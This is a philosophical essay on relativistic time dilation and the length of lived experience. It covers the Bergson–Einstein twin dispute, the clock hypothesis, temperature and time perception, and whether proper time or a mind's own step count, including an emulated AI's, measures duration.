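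In April of the same year, the French physicist Paul Langevin gave a lecture that made the idea famous. He began with matter, saying that a sample of radium that goes away and comes back will have decayed less than one that stayed put. He then imagined a traveller who returns after 200 years on Earth, having lived through two years. This requires γ to be 100, which means a speed of 0.99995c and a turning point about a hundred light-years away. Radium loses half its atoms in about 1,600 years, so a sample in the traveller's luggage would lose fewer than one atom in a thousand, while a sample at home would lose about one in twelve.

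The German physicist Emil Wiechert independently worked out a similar case in 1911, in which a traveller flies on a circular path for 300 Earth years and experiences 75. This requires a γ of 4, or a speed of about 0.97c. Some years later he proposed measuring the time elapsed on a body either by counting oscillations of light or by how much a living thing on it had aged, treating the two as interchangeable, as other physicists did. They saw the step from radium to a person as a change of example, and it was a philosopher who treated it as a substantive claim.

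### Bergson's objection

Henri Bergson was then the most celebrated philosopher in France. His central notion was duration, the continuous flow of inner life as we live it, before we divide it into units and measure it. In April 1922 he met Einstein, whom Langevin had invited to lecture in Paris, at the French Philosophical Society. Bergson (1922), in *Remarks on the Theory of Relativity*, began by saying that he had come to listen, and that he saw in Einstein's work a new physics and in some ways a new manner of thinking. He published *Duration and Simultaneity* a few months later. In its preface, quoted in *The Theories of Relativity and Bergson's Philosophy of Duration and Simultaneity* (2020), he says he had wanted to find out how far his concept of duration was compatible with Einstein's views on time.

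In *Revisiting the Einstein-Bergson debate*, the philosopher of physics Luka Vinck (2026) reconstructs Bergson's case. His version is much better than the historian's caricature, in which Bergson failed to understand the theory. It starts from the thought that we cannot conceive of a time without imagining that somebody lives through it. A number that a physicist assigns to somebody else's clock may be useful, but we can ask whether anyone's experience corresponds to it.

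Two observers, A and B, in steady relative motion each calculate that the other's time runs slow. If these calculations described what the other person lives through, each would be living more slowly than the other, which is a contradiction, and neither has a better claim to be right. So the calculations must describe how things appear from a chosen standpoint. Bergson compared the physicist to a painter who makes a distant figure tiny on the canvas but does not conclude that the person has shrunk. To find out how time goes for B, we have to put ourselves in B's place, where time passes normally. The principle of relativity guarantees this, because it requires observers in all inertial frames to have the same experiences in the same conditions. Bergson concluded that the theory's many times are products of calculation and are compatible with a single time that everyone lives through.

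Most of this is right, and it is close to the conclusion of the argument from clocks to minds. Bergson reached it in much the same way, from the principle of relativity. He and the physicists agreed that the traveller would notice nothing odd during the journey.

They disagreed about what happens when the traveller returns. Bergson used Langevin's numbers and called the man at home Peter and the man in the projectile Paul. Peter calculates that Paul has aged two years while he himself has aged two hundred. Bergson objected that this calculation describes an image of Paul in Peter's mind, and that we should ask the living Paul. He argued that from Paul's standpoint the projectile is at rest and the Earth flies off and comes back, so everything we said about Peter also holds for Paul. Bergson concluded that if Peter lived two hundred years, so did Paul, and the two have "gone through the same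 duration and aged equally".

Bergson knew that Paul has to turn round, but he argued that acceleration is as reciprocal as steady motion. When a train brakes, the passengers feel a jolt and people on the embankment do not. He attributed this to the train being made of many parts that resist being moved relative to each other. With two indivisible particles in empty space, he argued, each would simply see the other's motion change.

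Vinck answers that a change of motion needs a cause, and that the cause acts in a particular place. If Paul fires an engine, the force acts on him and his ship, not on Peter. Vinck adds, in terms Bergson should have accepted, that Paul lives through the acceleration and Peter does not, so their inner lives are no longer interchangeable. Einstein had published much the same reply in 1918, in a dialogue between a critic and a relativist. The relativist says that only inertial frames are equivalent in special relativity, and that the travelling clock does not stay at rest in a single inertial frame.

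Bergson's error can be explained more simply, without relying on what Paul feels. Bergson showed that each observer's time passes at the normal rate for that observer, and wrongly inferred that the same total time passes for both. Two people can walk with the same stride length but take different numbers of strides if their paths differ in length. Similarly, the principle of relativity ensures that time passes at the normal rate for each observer, but the proper time between departure and reunion depends on the path, and the bend in Paul's path reduces it.

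The idea that everyone lives in a single shared time fails even if nobody accelerates. Suppose the first ship travels to the star at constant speed, and a second ship, already heading for the Earth at constant speed, copies its clock reading as they pass. Ten years go by for the sister at home, while each crew lives through three years, if their lives match their clocks. If everyone lived in a single time, the two crews' years would add up to the sister's ten, but they add up to six. Acceleration cannot explain the difference, because neither ship accelerates.

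Someone could defend the single time by denying that the crews' lives match their clocks. Bergson himself could not easily do this. *What Bergson should have said about special relativity* (Kügler, 2020) quotes him as writing that the motion of the clock hands flows alongside the physicist's own inner duration and measures it. Together with later measurements on muons and atomic clocks, this implies that Paul lives through two years. Those measurements had not been made in 1922, and Kügler points out that this left more room for metaphysical arguments than there is now.

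In Paris, Einstein replied that there is no philosopher's time, only a psychological time that differs from the physicist's. He meant that we cannot infer from the order of our perceptions which distant events happened together, because light takes time to reach us. That is true, but it does not establish how long the journey lasts for Paul. If psychological time and physical time are different things, a physicist needs a connection between them before saying that a traveller, or an organism in a box, has lived through an instant. Einstein assumed this connection in his Zurich remark.

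Bergson made a better point about simultaneity at the same meeting. Einstein's method for deciding whether distant events happen at the same time relies on an observer who can tell that an event coincides with the reading of a clock beside it. Bergson thought that we grasp this local coincidence directly, in a single act of attention. He imagined microbes who would find the train and the watch beside it as far apart as we find distant towns, and who would object to Einstein treating the two as local. The objection has some merit in principle, but light crosses three metres in ten nanoseconds, so at that distance it would matter only to observers who cared about ten-nanosecond differences, and human perception is nowhere near that fine.

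Recent scholars agree that Bergson was wrong about the twins but differ on how much of the rest of his argument holds up. Vinck thinks he was right that nobody directly experiences time dilation. Aeon's *Who really won when Bergson and Einstein debated time* says he made one technical error but credits him with the larger insight that time is more than what clocks measure. Kügler rejects the usual charge that Bergson was incompetent, saying he knew the theory well enough to understand its consequences. He blames the error mainly on Bergson's convictions that philosophical intuition can reach something absolute and that philosophy should stay close to common sense, which, like Bergson, assumes a single time for everyone.

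The most useful suggestion is that Bergson was right about what real time is but wrong that there is only one. In an appendix to the second edition, from 1923, he described real time as what a real clock indicates, which Kügler takes to be proper time. Savitt (2020), in *What Bergson Should have said to Einstein*, argues that he could have held that there is genuine time along each twin's worldline, since events succeed one another along both. Bergson would then have kept lived duration and given up only its unity. This suggestion may be too kind to him, since he had set out to defend the unity of time. *Time as Form* treats the whole dispute as being about simultaneity at a distance, with psychological time as a side issue. If that is right, the dispute was never centred on how long a trip lasts for the traveller, though experiments have since come closest to settling that part.

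### If the mind is not physical

A philosopher today who accepts all the clock measurements but doubts that Paul lives through only two years must reject the dependence premise. Physicalists cannot reject it, because they think experience is nothing more than physical processes. Dualists think experience is something more. Some believe in a soul distinct from the body, and others only in nonphysical experiences that the brain produces.

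The premise is weaker than physicalism, however. It requires only that the same brain activity always go with the same experience, whatever connects the two. A dualist has good reason to accept something like this, since drugs and brain injuries plainly change what people experience.

A reader asked the philosopher William Lane Craig, a dualist, how an immaterial self could undergo time dilation. The reader could see why a brain would slow down along with a light clock, since both are made of matter, but a soul is not. In *Immaterial Agents and Time Dilation*, Craig (2019) replied that the soul thinks together with the brain and is not a ghost in a machine. When neural processes slow down relative to an observer at rest, so does thinking, just as a person whose brain is impaired cannot think normally. He found this no more puzzling than feeling pain when a brick lands on one's foot.

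This seems an adequate reply to the reader, but the comparison with an impaired brain is poor. A sedated person reacts late by her own watch, and a doctor at the bedside could measure the delay, whereas the traveller is not late by any clock on the ship. Craig's answer also leaves open why the soul should keep pace with the brain in every frame, which a sceptic would want to know.

Whether a traveller's experience follows proper time depends on what sort of law links brains to experiences. According to one possible law, each second of proper time that a brain spends in a given activity produces one second of the matching experience. All observers agree on a brain's proper time, so they can all state this law in the same form. Another law might tie experience to coordinate time in one special frame, such as the Sun's. The principle of relativity does not rule out this second law, because the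 principle concerns physical laws and a law linking brains to experiences is only half physical.

Ordinary life does not rule out a mind that departs from its owner's proper time either. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so γ exceeds 1 by five parts in a billion. A mind that kept the Sun's time would gain about a sixth of a second a year on its owner's watch, and no one would notice. Our thoughts seem to keep step with our clocks, but this is very weak evidence for the dependence premise at high speeds.

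The case against the rival law is theoretical. The law privileges one frame, though no physical phenomenon does. If the mismatch affected what people did, the button in the cabin would reveal it, and if it did not, they could never report it. This seems to me a strong reason to prefer the law stated in proper time, but it appeals to simplicity, and dualists already reject the simplest account of the mind.

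The philosopher Neil Sinhababu has a more ambitious argument, which would tie experiences to brains whether or not they are physical. Sinhababu (2023), in *Qualia share their correlates' locations*, is about *qualia*, the elements of what it is like to have an experience, such as the blueness of a seen sky. The correlate of such an element is the brain activity that most directly constitutes or causes it. He argues as follows:

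- The relativistic premise: whatever happens at the same time as a physical event according to every frame also happens where that event does.
- The timing premise: qualia share times with their correlates in all reference frames.
- Conclusion: qualia share their correlates' locations.

The relativistic premise comes from the relativity of simultaneity, because observers in relative motion all agree that two events are simultaneous only if the events happen in the same place. Sinhababu imagines that Michelle looks at the sky in Chicago and that her sensation of blue is located in Washington. Suppose that the sensation and the brain activity that causes it are simultaneous in the frame of the ground. The cities are about 960 kilometres apart, which light covers in 3.2 milliseconds, so in the frame of a train heading for Washington at 0.8c, the sensation would come about four milliseconds before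 the brain activity. The effect would precede its cause, which relativity does not allow in any frame.

He offers two kinds of evidence for the timing premise. First, when he opens his eyes to a clear sky, he notices no delay before the blue appears. Second, the causes we observe do not skip over time. A song heard yesterday can lead someone to buy the album tomorrow only through changes in her brain that last through the time between. If the correlate is the last physical step before the sensation, nothing is left to carry its influence across a gap, so there should be no gap. Bertrand Russell made a version of the whole argument in 1927 but did not think it worth pursuing. Robert Weingard in 1977 and Michael Lockwood in 1984 each rediscovered it, unaware of Russell's version.

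A headache's location matters for its duration because proper time is measured along a path through space and time. If the traveller's headache is always where its neural correlate is, it has a worldline, and an hour of proper time can pass along it. A headache with no location would still begin and end at some time in each frame, but the frames would disagree about how long it lasted. It would have no proper time of its own, so the only way to settle the disagreement would be to use the brain's.

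A dualist can object that every experiment supporting the relativistic premise was on physical things, and that a nonphysical sensation might happen at the same time as its physical correlate in every frame without being anywhere. Sinhababu replies that this would require a second explanation of when things happen, with no evidence in its favour. He also gives a reply he considers deeper, that time and space form a single structure, so whatever has a place in time has a place in space. This second reply comes close to assuming what the dualist denies. A dualist could say that a sensation happens, in any frame, whenever its correlate happens in that frame. This rule is consistent, treats all frames alike, and gives the sensation a time without a place. Sinhababu is right that it is an addition to the theory, but a critic may find it a small one.

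It makes little difference to the traveller's case which side of this exchange is right. If each of Paul's experiences happens at the same time as its neural correlate in every frame, then his experiences line up with the events in his brain, and his brain has two years' worth of those events. This argument needs only the premise about timing, not the claim about location.

The timing premise has weaknesses too. Sinhababu grants that introspection cannot detect very short delays, and that evidence about how physical things cause other physical things gives only modest support to a claim about nonphysical effects. A short delay would undermine his conclusion about location but would hardly affect duration. If every sensation came ten milliseconds after its correlate by the brain's proper time, the whole stream would start and end ten milliseconds late. Michael Pelczar, more radically, holds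 that experiences are not in time at all, and argues that introspection alone does not show that they follow one another. Sinhababu sets this view aside as beyond the scope of his paper. On Pelczar's view, it is unclear what it would mean for the trip to last two years for Paul.

*Special Relativity and physicalism*, by the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2017), argues in the opposite direction, from relativity to the conclusion that experiences are *not* physical. Pruss starts from the claim that there is always a plain fact about whether someone feels cold at the same time as she sees a red cube. But the two perceptions very probably depend on different places in the brain, and events in different places are simultaneous only relative to a frame. The argument concludes that the perceptions cannot be physical events. Pruss doubts that it is very strong. One of his readers commented that no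 two parts of a brain are more than a billionth of a light-second apart, while experience changes over something like a tenth of a second, and that he rarely experiences two things as positively simultaneous anyway. Both points weaken the argument. A fact about simultaneity that is vague by a tenth of a second cannot conflict with a disagreement between frames that is a hundred million times smaller.

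Pruss also describes how a physicalist could escape altogether, by separating mental time from physical time. His example is for functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. He describes a universe with four dimensions of space and one of time, which contains a copy of Napoleon's entire life laid out along the fourth dimension of space instead of time. The copy exists for a single instant, but its parts stand in the same causal relations to one another as the stages of Napoleon's life did. A functionalist will plausibly say that the copy has all fifty-one years of Napoleon's mental life in no physical time.

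The same commenter doubted that such a copy is possible, since causation may require time. Pruss, who is not a physicalist, finds the separation of the two times quite plausible in any case. A functionalist who accepts the copy can also accept that Langevin's traveller lives through two years, because her brain passes through two years' worth of states on the way. But the functionalist would deny that she lives through two years because her watch records two years.

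## The difference between a slower process and less time

We can measure how long the trip lasts for Langevin's traveller by her watch or by the states her brain passes through, and the two agree because nothing on the trip changes how fast her brain works by ship's time. But fever, cold, drugs and, for a program, a different chip all change how many steps a process completes in a second of its own proper time. So a process may complete fewer steps than usual either because less proper time has elapsed for it or because it completes fewer steps per second of proper time.

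If f is the process rate and τ the proper time, the number of completed steps is

N = ∫ f dτ.

The integral multiplies the rate at each moment by the sliver of proper time that passes then, and adds up the results along the worldline. If f is constant and the process moves at a steady speed, the proper time is t/γ, where t is the coordinate time, and the formula becomes

N = f·t/γ.

Suppose the traveller and her sister both have hearts that beat 70 times a minute. The outward trip to the star takes five years in the Earth's frame and three on board, so the traveller's heart beats about 110 million times on the way and her sister's about 184 million times. If the sister took a drug that slowed her heart to 42 beats a minute, it too would beat only about 110 million times. The counts would match because the drug cuts f to three-fifths of its usual value, while the flight cuts the proper time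 to three-fifths of the coordinate time.

Nobody could tell from the heartbeats alone whether the traveller's heart had slowed or less time had passed for the traveller. Other processes in the same body would show the difference. If less time had passed, the traveller's hair would have grown for only three years, while the sister's would have grown for five.

### Changing one factor at a time

A pendulum clock swings at a rate proportional to the square root of the strength of gravity. If someone carries it a kilometre uphill, gravity weakens by about three parts in ten thousand (ignoring the pull of the hill itself), and the clock loses about 14 seconds a day. Proper time passes slightly faster up there, by about nine billionths of a second a day, which an atomic clock on the same shelf would show. The pendulum completes fewer swings even though more time has passed for it, and the drop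 in its rate is over a billion times larger than the gain in proper time.

A chilled watch is an even cleaner example of a change in rate alone. The quartz crystal in an ordinary wristwatch vibrates at its intended frequency at around 25 °C, and at freezing point it runs about 20 parts in a million slow. A watch left in ice therefore loses nearly two seconds a day against an identical watch on the table beside it. The two watches are at rest relative to each other and at the same height, so the same proper time passes for both.

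The muons in the CERN storage ring show the opposite case. A muon has no steps to count, but its chance of decaying in each microsecond of its own proper time plays the part of f. That chance is about 37 per cent whether the muon is at rest or in the ring. By laboratory clocks, a muon in the ring has about a 1.5 per cent chance of decaying in each microsecond, because only a twenty-ninth of a microsecond of proper time passes for the muon in that interval.

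Cold affects different processes by different amounts, whereas steady motion slows them all by the same factor. Cold slows a quartz clock by about 20 parts in a million and the souring of milk severalfold, and it has no noticeable effect on the decay of uranium.

### When acceleration upsets a clock

The formula for N still holds when speed changes, as long as acceleration itself does not alter f. Physicists call this condition the *clock hypothesis*, the assumption that an accelerating clock runs, at each moment, at the same rate as a steadily moving clock with the same speed. *Time in the theory of relativity* (2013) explains where the hypothesis enters the calculation. The physicist divides the accelerating clock's path into short stretches and imagines a steadily moving clock keeping pace with it on each one. She assumes that the two clocks record the same time over each stretch, and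 adds up the times. The proper time along the path follows from the geometry without reference to any accelerating clock, so it is a further claim that a particular clock will record it.

Koks (1998), in *Does a clock's acceleration affect its timing rate?*, adds the hypothesis to Einstein's two postulates as a third and notes that it "applies to much more than just clocks". It covers a heart or a brain on a turning spaceship. Sommerfeld called this extra assumption unprovable in 1913.

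Some clocks violate the clock hypothesis. A pendulum clock on a rocket would tick twice as fast at an acceleration of 4g as at g, and it would stop when the engine shut off. The philosophers of physics Brown and Read (2015), in *Clarifying possible misconceptions in the foundations of general relativity*, quote Arthur Eddington's remark about an accelerating clock: "We may force it into its track by continually hitting it". Eddington added that this might be bad for its timekeeping. Brown and Read think the word "hypothesis" is misleading, because whether a clock satisfies it depends on how the clock is built. They prefer to call it the clock *condition*, which a clock can meet at one acceleration and fail at a higher one.

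Even extraordinary accelerations barely disturb the best clocks. Pound and Rebka used iron nuclei as clocks when they measured the effect of height, and heat made those nuclei vibrate with accelerations of up to 10¹⁶ g. In 1960, a rough calculation by C. W. Sherwin showed that this vibration distorts a nucleus too little to shift its frequency appreciably. The muons at CERN underwent 10¹⁸ g. A decade after that experiment, Eisele used the theory of the weak interaction, which causes muon decay, to calculate how much such an acceleration should change a muon's lifetime. The correction was many orders of magnitude smaller than the experiment could detect.

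Eisele noted that the magnetic fields expected near radio pulsars, which are rapidly spinning collapsed stars, could accelerate even muons hard enough to alter their decay by almost one per cent. Brown and Read conclude that for any clock there is in principle some force that would break it. They cite the textbook by Charles Misner, Kip Thorne and John Wheeler: "Velocity produces a universal time dilation; acceleration does not."

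As a clock, the human brain is far more sensitive to acceleration than a muon. Most people without a pressure suit lose consciousness at around 5g, about 10¹⁷ times less than the muons' acceleration. The prediction still holds for a traveller who accelerates at 1g, since her brain works under that acceleration all her life. But if she turned her ship round at 10g and blacked out, her brain's activity would fall behind her proper time because of the acceleration's effect on her body, not because of relativity.

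The same point affects the definition of an *ideal clock*. An ideal clock is usually defined as one whose reading depends only on the proper time along its worldline, and not on temperature, jolts or design. Brown and Read prefer to define it as a mechanism that, in steady motion, keeps step with the time variable in the fundamental laws for the non-gravitational forces. They worry that if the definition guarantees that acceleration doesn't affect an ideal clock, readers will forget that every real clock is affected by some accelerations.

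The parts of a real clock are in different places, so they have different proper times when the clock accelerates, but the difference is small. *Proper-time measurement in accelerated relativistic systems* (2019) considers a clock 10 metres long that accelerates along its length from rest to nine-tenths of the speed of light. By the paper's formula, the proper times of its two ends then differ by at most about 49 nanoseconds. For a brain ten centimetres across, the difference would be at most about half a nanosecond.

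The other complication is that most real clocks are too intricate for physicists to easily calculate how they respond to acceleration. A light clock, in which a pulse of light bounces between two mirrors, is simple enough to analyse. *Light Clocks and the Clock Hypothesis* (2013), by the philosopher Samuel Fletcher, proves that for any path a massive object can take, in any spacetime, there is a light clock that measures the path's proper time as accurately and regularly as one likes.

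The clock has to be small enough because its mirrors gain speed while the pulse is in flight, and a shorter clock gives them less time to do so. If the mirrors face each other along the direction of an acceleration a, at a distance L apart, each tick is off by a fraction of roughly aL/2c². For a one-metre clock at g, the error is about five parts in 10¹⁷. At the muons' 10¹⁸ g, the clock would have to be under a fiftieth of a millimetre long to keep the error to one part in a thousand.

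The theorem proves that suitable clocks are possible in theory, but not that any particular watch or brain is one. It also relies on light taking the paths the geometry assigns to it. Menon, Linnemann and Read (2018), in *Clocks and Chronogeometry*, report that real light rays generally do not follow those paths in certain rotating spacetimes, and discuss what this means for the proof.

Quantum physics also limits Fletcher's theorem in practice. The light clock in *Quantum and classical effects in a light-clock falling in Schwarzschild geometry* (2019) has ordinary mirrors but quantum light, and the time it measures deviates from the proper time of an observer travelling with it. Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem makes the clock hypothesis redundant. Harvey Brown treats the hypothesis as an extra assumption about how clocks work, while Bacelar Valente's *What do light clocks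 say to us regarding the so-called clock hypothesis?* (2018) uses the theorem to question whether relativity needs that assumption.

### Body temperature and the judged minute

People's process rates vary too, though far less than an emulation's could. Chemical reactions speed up with warmth, so if some chemical process in the brain keeps time, a fever should make it run fast. Marcel François tested this idea in 1927 and the physiologist Hudson Hoagland in 1933. *Perceiving the Passing of Time* (Phillips 2013) reports that Hoagland experimented on his wife when she had a fever and found that events seemed to her to take longer as her temperature rose.

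Later experimenters mostly asked people to produce an interval, for example by pressing a button once to start and again when they thought a minute had passed. The results are easy to misread because a shorter interval means that subjective time runs faster. Matthews and Meck explain in *Temporal Cognition* that anything that speeds up subjective time during the task makes the target seem to arrive sooner, so the person stops early.

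The simplest explanation uses the formula for N. *Frequency matters* (Hines, Poulter and colleagues, 2023) describes a brain that has learned that ten cycles of some internal rhythm make a second. If heat speeds up the rhythm, the tenth cycle comes after 0.9 seconds, and the person reports that a second has passed. If cold slows it, the tenth cycle comes after 1.1 seconds. The person always waits for the same number of cycles, N, so the time she produces is N/f, and a change in that time reflects a change in f.

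They review several experiments of this kind. In 1993, Peter Hancock warmed people's heads with a heated helmet, measured their ear temperature, and compared the results with a placebo condition. In 1966, Alan Baddeley asked 20 divers to count up to a minute and found that they counted more slowly after cold water had cooled them. The last column below applies the formula to their results.

| Experiment | Change in temperature | Target | Usual time produced | Time after the change | Implied change in rate |
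|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated helmet | +0.8 °C | 1 second | 1.056 s | 0.981 s | +8% |
| Heated helmet | +0.8 °C | 41 seconds | 46.0 s | 40.0 s | +15% |
| Cooled divers | −1.3 °C | 60 seconds | about 64 s | about 70 s | −9% |

In a third experiment, published in 1998, Jürgen Aschoff kept seven people in an underground isolation unit for several days and let their body temperature vary naturally. When someone was a few tenths of a degree warmer, they might reproduce a ten-second interval in about a second less.

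*Feeling the heat* (1995), by the psychologists John Wearden and Ian Penton-Voak, reviews experiments from 1927 to 1993 on body temperature and the sense of time. Most used intervals under 100 seconds and probably involved counting. In almost all of them, subjective time ran faster when body temperature rose above normal, and higher temperatures generally produced a larger effect. Subjective time ran slower when body temperature fell below normal, but few experiments tested this.

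The sizes of the effects fit a single chemical clock less well. As a rule of thumb, a rise of 10 °C makes a chemical reaction two to three times faster, so 0.8 °C should speed it up by 6 to 9 per cent. The helmet's effect on the one-second interval was within that range, but its effect on the 41-second interval was about twice as large, although a single clock should have sped up equally for both. A few tenths of a degree should have changed Aschoff's intervals by 2 or 3 per cent, but the reported change was about 10 per cent.

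A stricter test is to measure how each person's rate varies with temperature. On an Arrhenius plot, which shows the logarithm of a rate against the inverse of absolute temperature, the slope of the line depends on the reaction that sets the pace. If the same reaction paces everyone's clock, everyone tested should have the same slope, as Hancock (1993) points out in *Body Temperature Influences on Time Perception*.

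The main rival explanation is arousal. A hot and uncomfortable person is more alert or stressed, which speeds up the internal clock. Wearden and Penton-Voak thought this the most promising explanation. Phillips mentions that cold shock has the same effect as raising body temperature, which is hard to explain by a reaction that slows down in the cold. Baddeley's divers provide some evidence against arousal. Counting speed rose with mouth temperature in 16 of the 20 divers but with heart rate in only 12, and the typical correlation was +0.5 for temperature and +0.2 for heart rate. But heart rate is only a crude measure of arousal, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.

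van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019), in *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, checked whether heat speeds up other mental processes along with the sense of time. They taught 27 men to produce a one-second interval and then immersed them up to the neck, on different days, in water at 36 °C and 38 °C. Towards the end of the hotter session, when their core temperature had risen, the men produced shorter intervals, and the extra shortening was about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also had a second to decide which of two flickering circles flickered more often, and when hot they decided faster.

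The experimenters fitted these decisions to a model in which evidence for each answer builds up until it reaches a threshold. In the hot water the men lowered the threshold, so they decided on less evidence. Evidence did not build up reliably faster, and it built up more slowly in the men whose produced seconds had shrunk most, perhaps because the heat distracted them. Heat does seem to speed up other processes. In *The Clamping of End-Tidal Carbon Dioxide Does Not Influence Cognitive Function Performance*, raising people's core temperature shortened their reaction times without loss of accuracy. Findings on whether heat speeds up the mind uniformly are therefore mixed at best. Someone with a fever is a poor model for an emulation on a faster chip, where every step of the program speeds up together.

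Rates can be measured more directly in animals. In rats, the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, produces a rhythm called theta at about eight cycles a second. According to Hines and colleagues, an early experiment found an average correlation of +0.96 between theta frequency and body temperature from 24 to 42 °C. However, warming isolated slices of the hippocampus from 33 to 39 °C did not reliably raise the frequency, so the effect may depend on the rest of the brain. Hines and colleagues hypothesize that heat also speeds up human theta and shortens judged intervals.

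All the human timing experiments measure judged duration, which could change without any change in felt duration. A diver who takes 70 seconds to count out a minute has misjudged it, but his error does not show whether those 70 seconds felt any shorter to him.

Phillips suggests that events can seem to last longer without the experience itself lasting longer, because people perceive duration partly by comparison with their own stream of thoughts. In an accident or a fever, more thoughts than usual may go by each second, so the outside world seems slow. He describes a rock climber whose one-second fall seems to last ten seconds. If her experience really lasted ten seconds, it would have to continue for nine seconds after she hit the ground, which is not credible. On his account, her experience lasts one second and contains an unusual amount of thinking. He adds that researchers still have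 to establish whether heat and drugs speed up thought in the way his account requires.

His account fits the proper-time view well. A supporter of the process-count view could accept everything he says about the fall and reply that "ten seconds of experience" just means a second with ten times as much thinking in it. Measurements of judged duration cannot decide between the two views, because supporters of both expect the climber to give the same report.

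### Why different clocks agree

Phillips also discusses the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's thought experiment about Speeded-Up Earth, where everything happens twice as fast as it does here. He holds that a man called Oscar and his counterpart on Speeded-Up Earth would be aware of duration in exactly the same way. If every process sped up by the same factor, the inhabitants could not detect the change by comparing processes. In the formula N = ∫ f dτ, doubling every f has the same effect as doubling every dτ. So the difference between a slower process and less time depends on some processes changing while others do not.

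Physicists have debated whether the universal slowing of clocks is something that happens to clocks or a fact about time. Brown and Read quote an argument from James Hartle's textbook on general relativity. Someone could insist that the Earth's surface is flat and that all rulers change length as they move away from the equator. Hartle thinks it simpler and more powerful to accept that the rulers are right and the surface is curved, and likewise to accept that clocks correctly measure distances in spacetime. (Brown and Read agree that spacetime is curved, but argue that comparing clocks at two heights in one place doesn't show it. It takes several such comparisons, far enough apart.)

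Hartle's argument fits the *geometrical view*, which holds that spacetime has a structure of its own, including a length for every worldline, whether or not a clock travels along it. A good clock measures this length as an odometer measures a road. A bad clock, such as the watch in the ice, measures it inaccurately but doesn't change it. The view explains why muons, atoms and hearts give the same elapsed time, since they all measure the same length.

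Harvey Brown's *dynamical view*, set out in his book *Physical Relativity*, reverses the order of explanation. On this view, clocks slow down because of the laws that govern the matter in them, and the structure of spacetime summarises how matter behaves under those laws. The old picture of an atom as an electron circling a nucleus roughly illustrates this. When the atom moves close to the speed of light, the nucleus's electric field flattens along the direction of motion, and the electron becomes harder to accelerate. Solving the equations in the Earth's frame shows that the electron takes γ times as long to go round, without using the length of a worldline.

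The two views predict the same readings for every clock, so no experiment on clocks can decide between them. Supporters of the dynamical view can point out that a structure in spacetime doesn't by itself explain why a lump of matter should measure it. Brown and Read make a related point about general relativity: the link between clocks and spacetime geometry does not follow directly from Einstein's equations for gravity, but also requires the assumption that special relativity holds in small regions.

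The main difficulty for the dynamical view is explaining why the laws for all non-gravitational forces keep the same form under the same changes of frame, even though the forces that hold atoms together differ greatly from the force that makes muons decay. Brown and Read call this agreement remarkable. The geometrical view attributes it to the spacetime that all the forces share, while on the dynamical view it is apparently a basic fact. Experiments support the agreement, because muon decay and the light absorbed by fast lithium ions both follow Einstein's γ to within the precision of the tests.

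The dynamical view gives some support to the process-count view because it treats proper time as ultimately a fact about how physical processes behave. If that is right, it isn't obviously a mistake to look to processes for the length of an experience. A critic might object that counting a mind's steps confuses a clock with what it measures, as if changing an odometer's gears could lengthen the road. This objection is strongest on the geometrical view, where proper time exists whatever clocks do.

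But on the dynamical view, proper time summarises something that *all* processes have in common, which it could not do if motion slowed them by different amounts. Suppose the laws of radioactive decay contained a limiting speed of 2c instead of c, and both these laws and those governing light took their simplest form in the Earth's frame. When the traveller returned from ten Earth years at 0.8c, her light clock would have advanced six years, but a radioactive sample in her luggage would have decayed for 10 × √(1 − 0.16), or about 9.2 years. No single amount of time would have passed for her. She could also detect her own motion by comparing the clock with the sample, which would violate the principle of relativity.

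Running an emulation on a faster chip produces this sort of disagreement without changing the laws. The emulation's steps speed up, while the radium on the shelf, the clock on the wall and the ageing of the chip's casing continue at the same rate. On Brown's view, the speedup is therefore a change in f, as it is on the geometrical view. A supporter of the process-count view can reply that the length of an experience depends only on the processes that produce it, so the radium is irrelevant. That may be true, but it is a claim about minds and needs support from outside the dynamical view of spacetime.

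## The argument from relativity to counting a mind's own steps

Relativity may seem the obvious source of support for the process-count view, because an outside clock gives the wrong length for a space traveller's experience. At least four arguments for the view start from relativity or ideas close to it. They draw on the lack of a universal time, the dependence of the traveller's experience on what happens in her own brain, the philosopher David Lewis's notion of "personal time", and Henri Poincaré's claim that no way of measuring time is truer than another.

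### If there is no universal time

In *Sentience and clock speed*, Tomasik (2011) asked an online forum whether how fast neurons fire is a good guide to the rate of experience. One respondent brought up special relativity and asked what would follow if an AI ran faster than a human in one reference frame but slower in another.

This can happen. Suppose an AI on Earth runs at 1.2 times human speed, and a human flies past on a ship at 0.8c. In one minute of the Earth's frame, the AI gets through 72 seconds' worth of steps and the human's brain through 36. In one minute of the ship's frame, the human's brain gets through 60 seconds' worth and the AI through only 43. Someone might conclude that clocks cannot measure the length of an experience at all:

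- No outside time: frames in relative motion disagree about how long an experience takes, and physics gives no reason to prefer one of them.
- One length: an experience nevertheless has a single length.
- No alternative: if outside time does not fix that length, the mind's own steps must.
- Conclusion: an experience lasts as long as the subject's process count says.

Physics supports the premise about outside time, and the proper-time and process-count views both assume that an experience has a single length. The mistake is the claim that a mind's own steps are the only alternative to outside time, because proper time is another. Mogensen thinks it is not quite right that special relativity leaves pains with no objective duration, because all observers agree on how long a pain lasted by the sufferer's own ideal clock. Mogensen takes this proper time to be the pain's objective duration.

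*The Subject in Subjective Time* reaches the same conclusion, although it favors subjective time as the one that counts. It grants that, because frames disagree about simultaneity, nobody can picture a headache as a series of moments that is the same for everyone, but the headache still has a single duration along the sufferer's own path.

In the thesis, "time from one's own perspective" has two meanings. Subjective time depends on how a mind registers time, whereas proper time depends only on the path through spacetime, so inanimate objects have it too. This distinction answers a critic who might object that proper time is just subjective time.

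Proper time also resolves the puzzle about the AI and the human on the ship. The AI gets through 72 seconds' worth of steps per minute of its own proper time and the human 60, and both figures are the same in every frame. The comparison flipped only because it used steps per unit of coordinate time. Even by that measure, it can flip only when the two minds think at fairly similar speeds. For a relative speed v, the ratio of their rates in any frame differs from the proper-time ratio by at most a factor of √((1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c)), which is 3 at 0.8c. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than the human would be faster in every frame unless their relative speed exceeded 0.999998c.

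The disagreements between frames about duration also don't support a step count. One run of Simone's whole life takes an hour by the computer's own clock. In a frame that moves past the computer with a γ of about 350,000, that run lasts forty years. But in the same frame an hour-long lunch in the next room also lasts forty years, and the slow run of Simone's life lasts 14 million. If the two computers sit side by side, the slow run takes longer than the fast one in every frame, whereas on the process-count view they take equally long.

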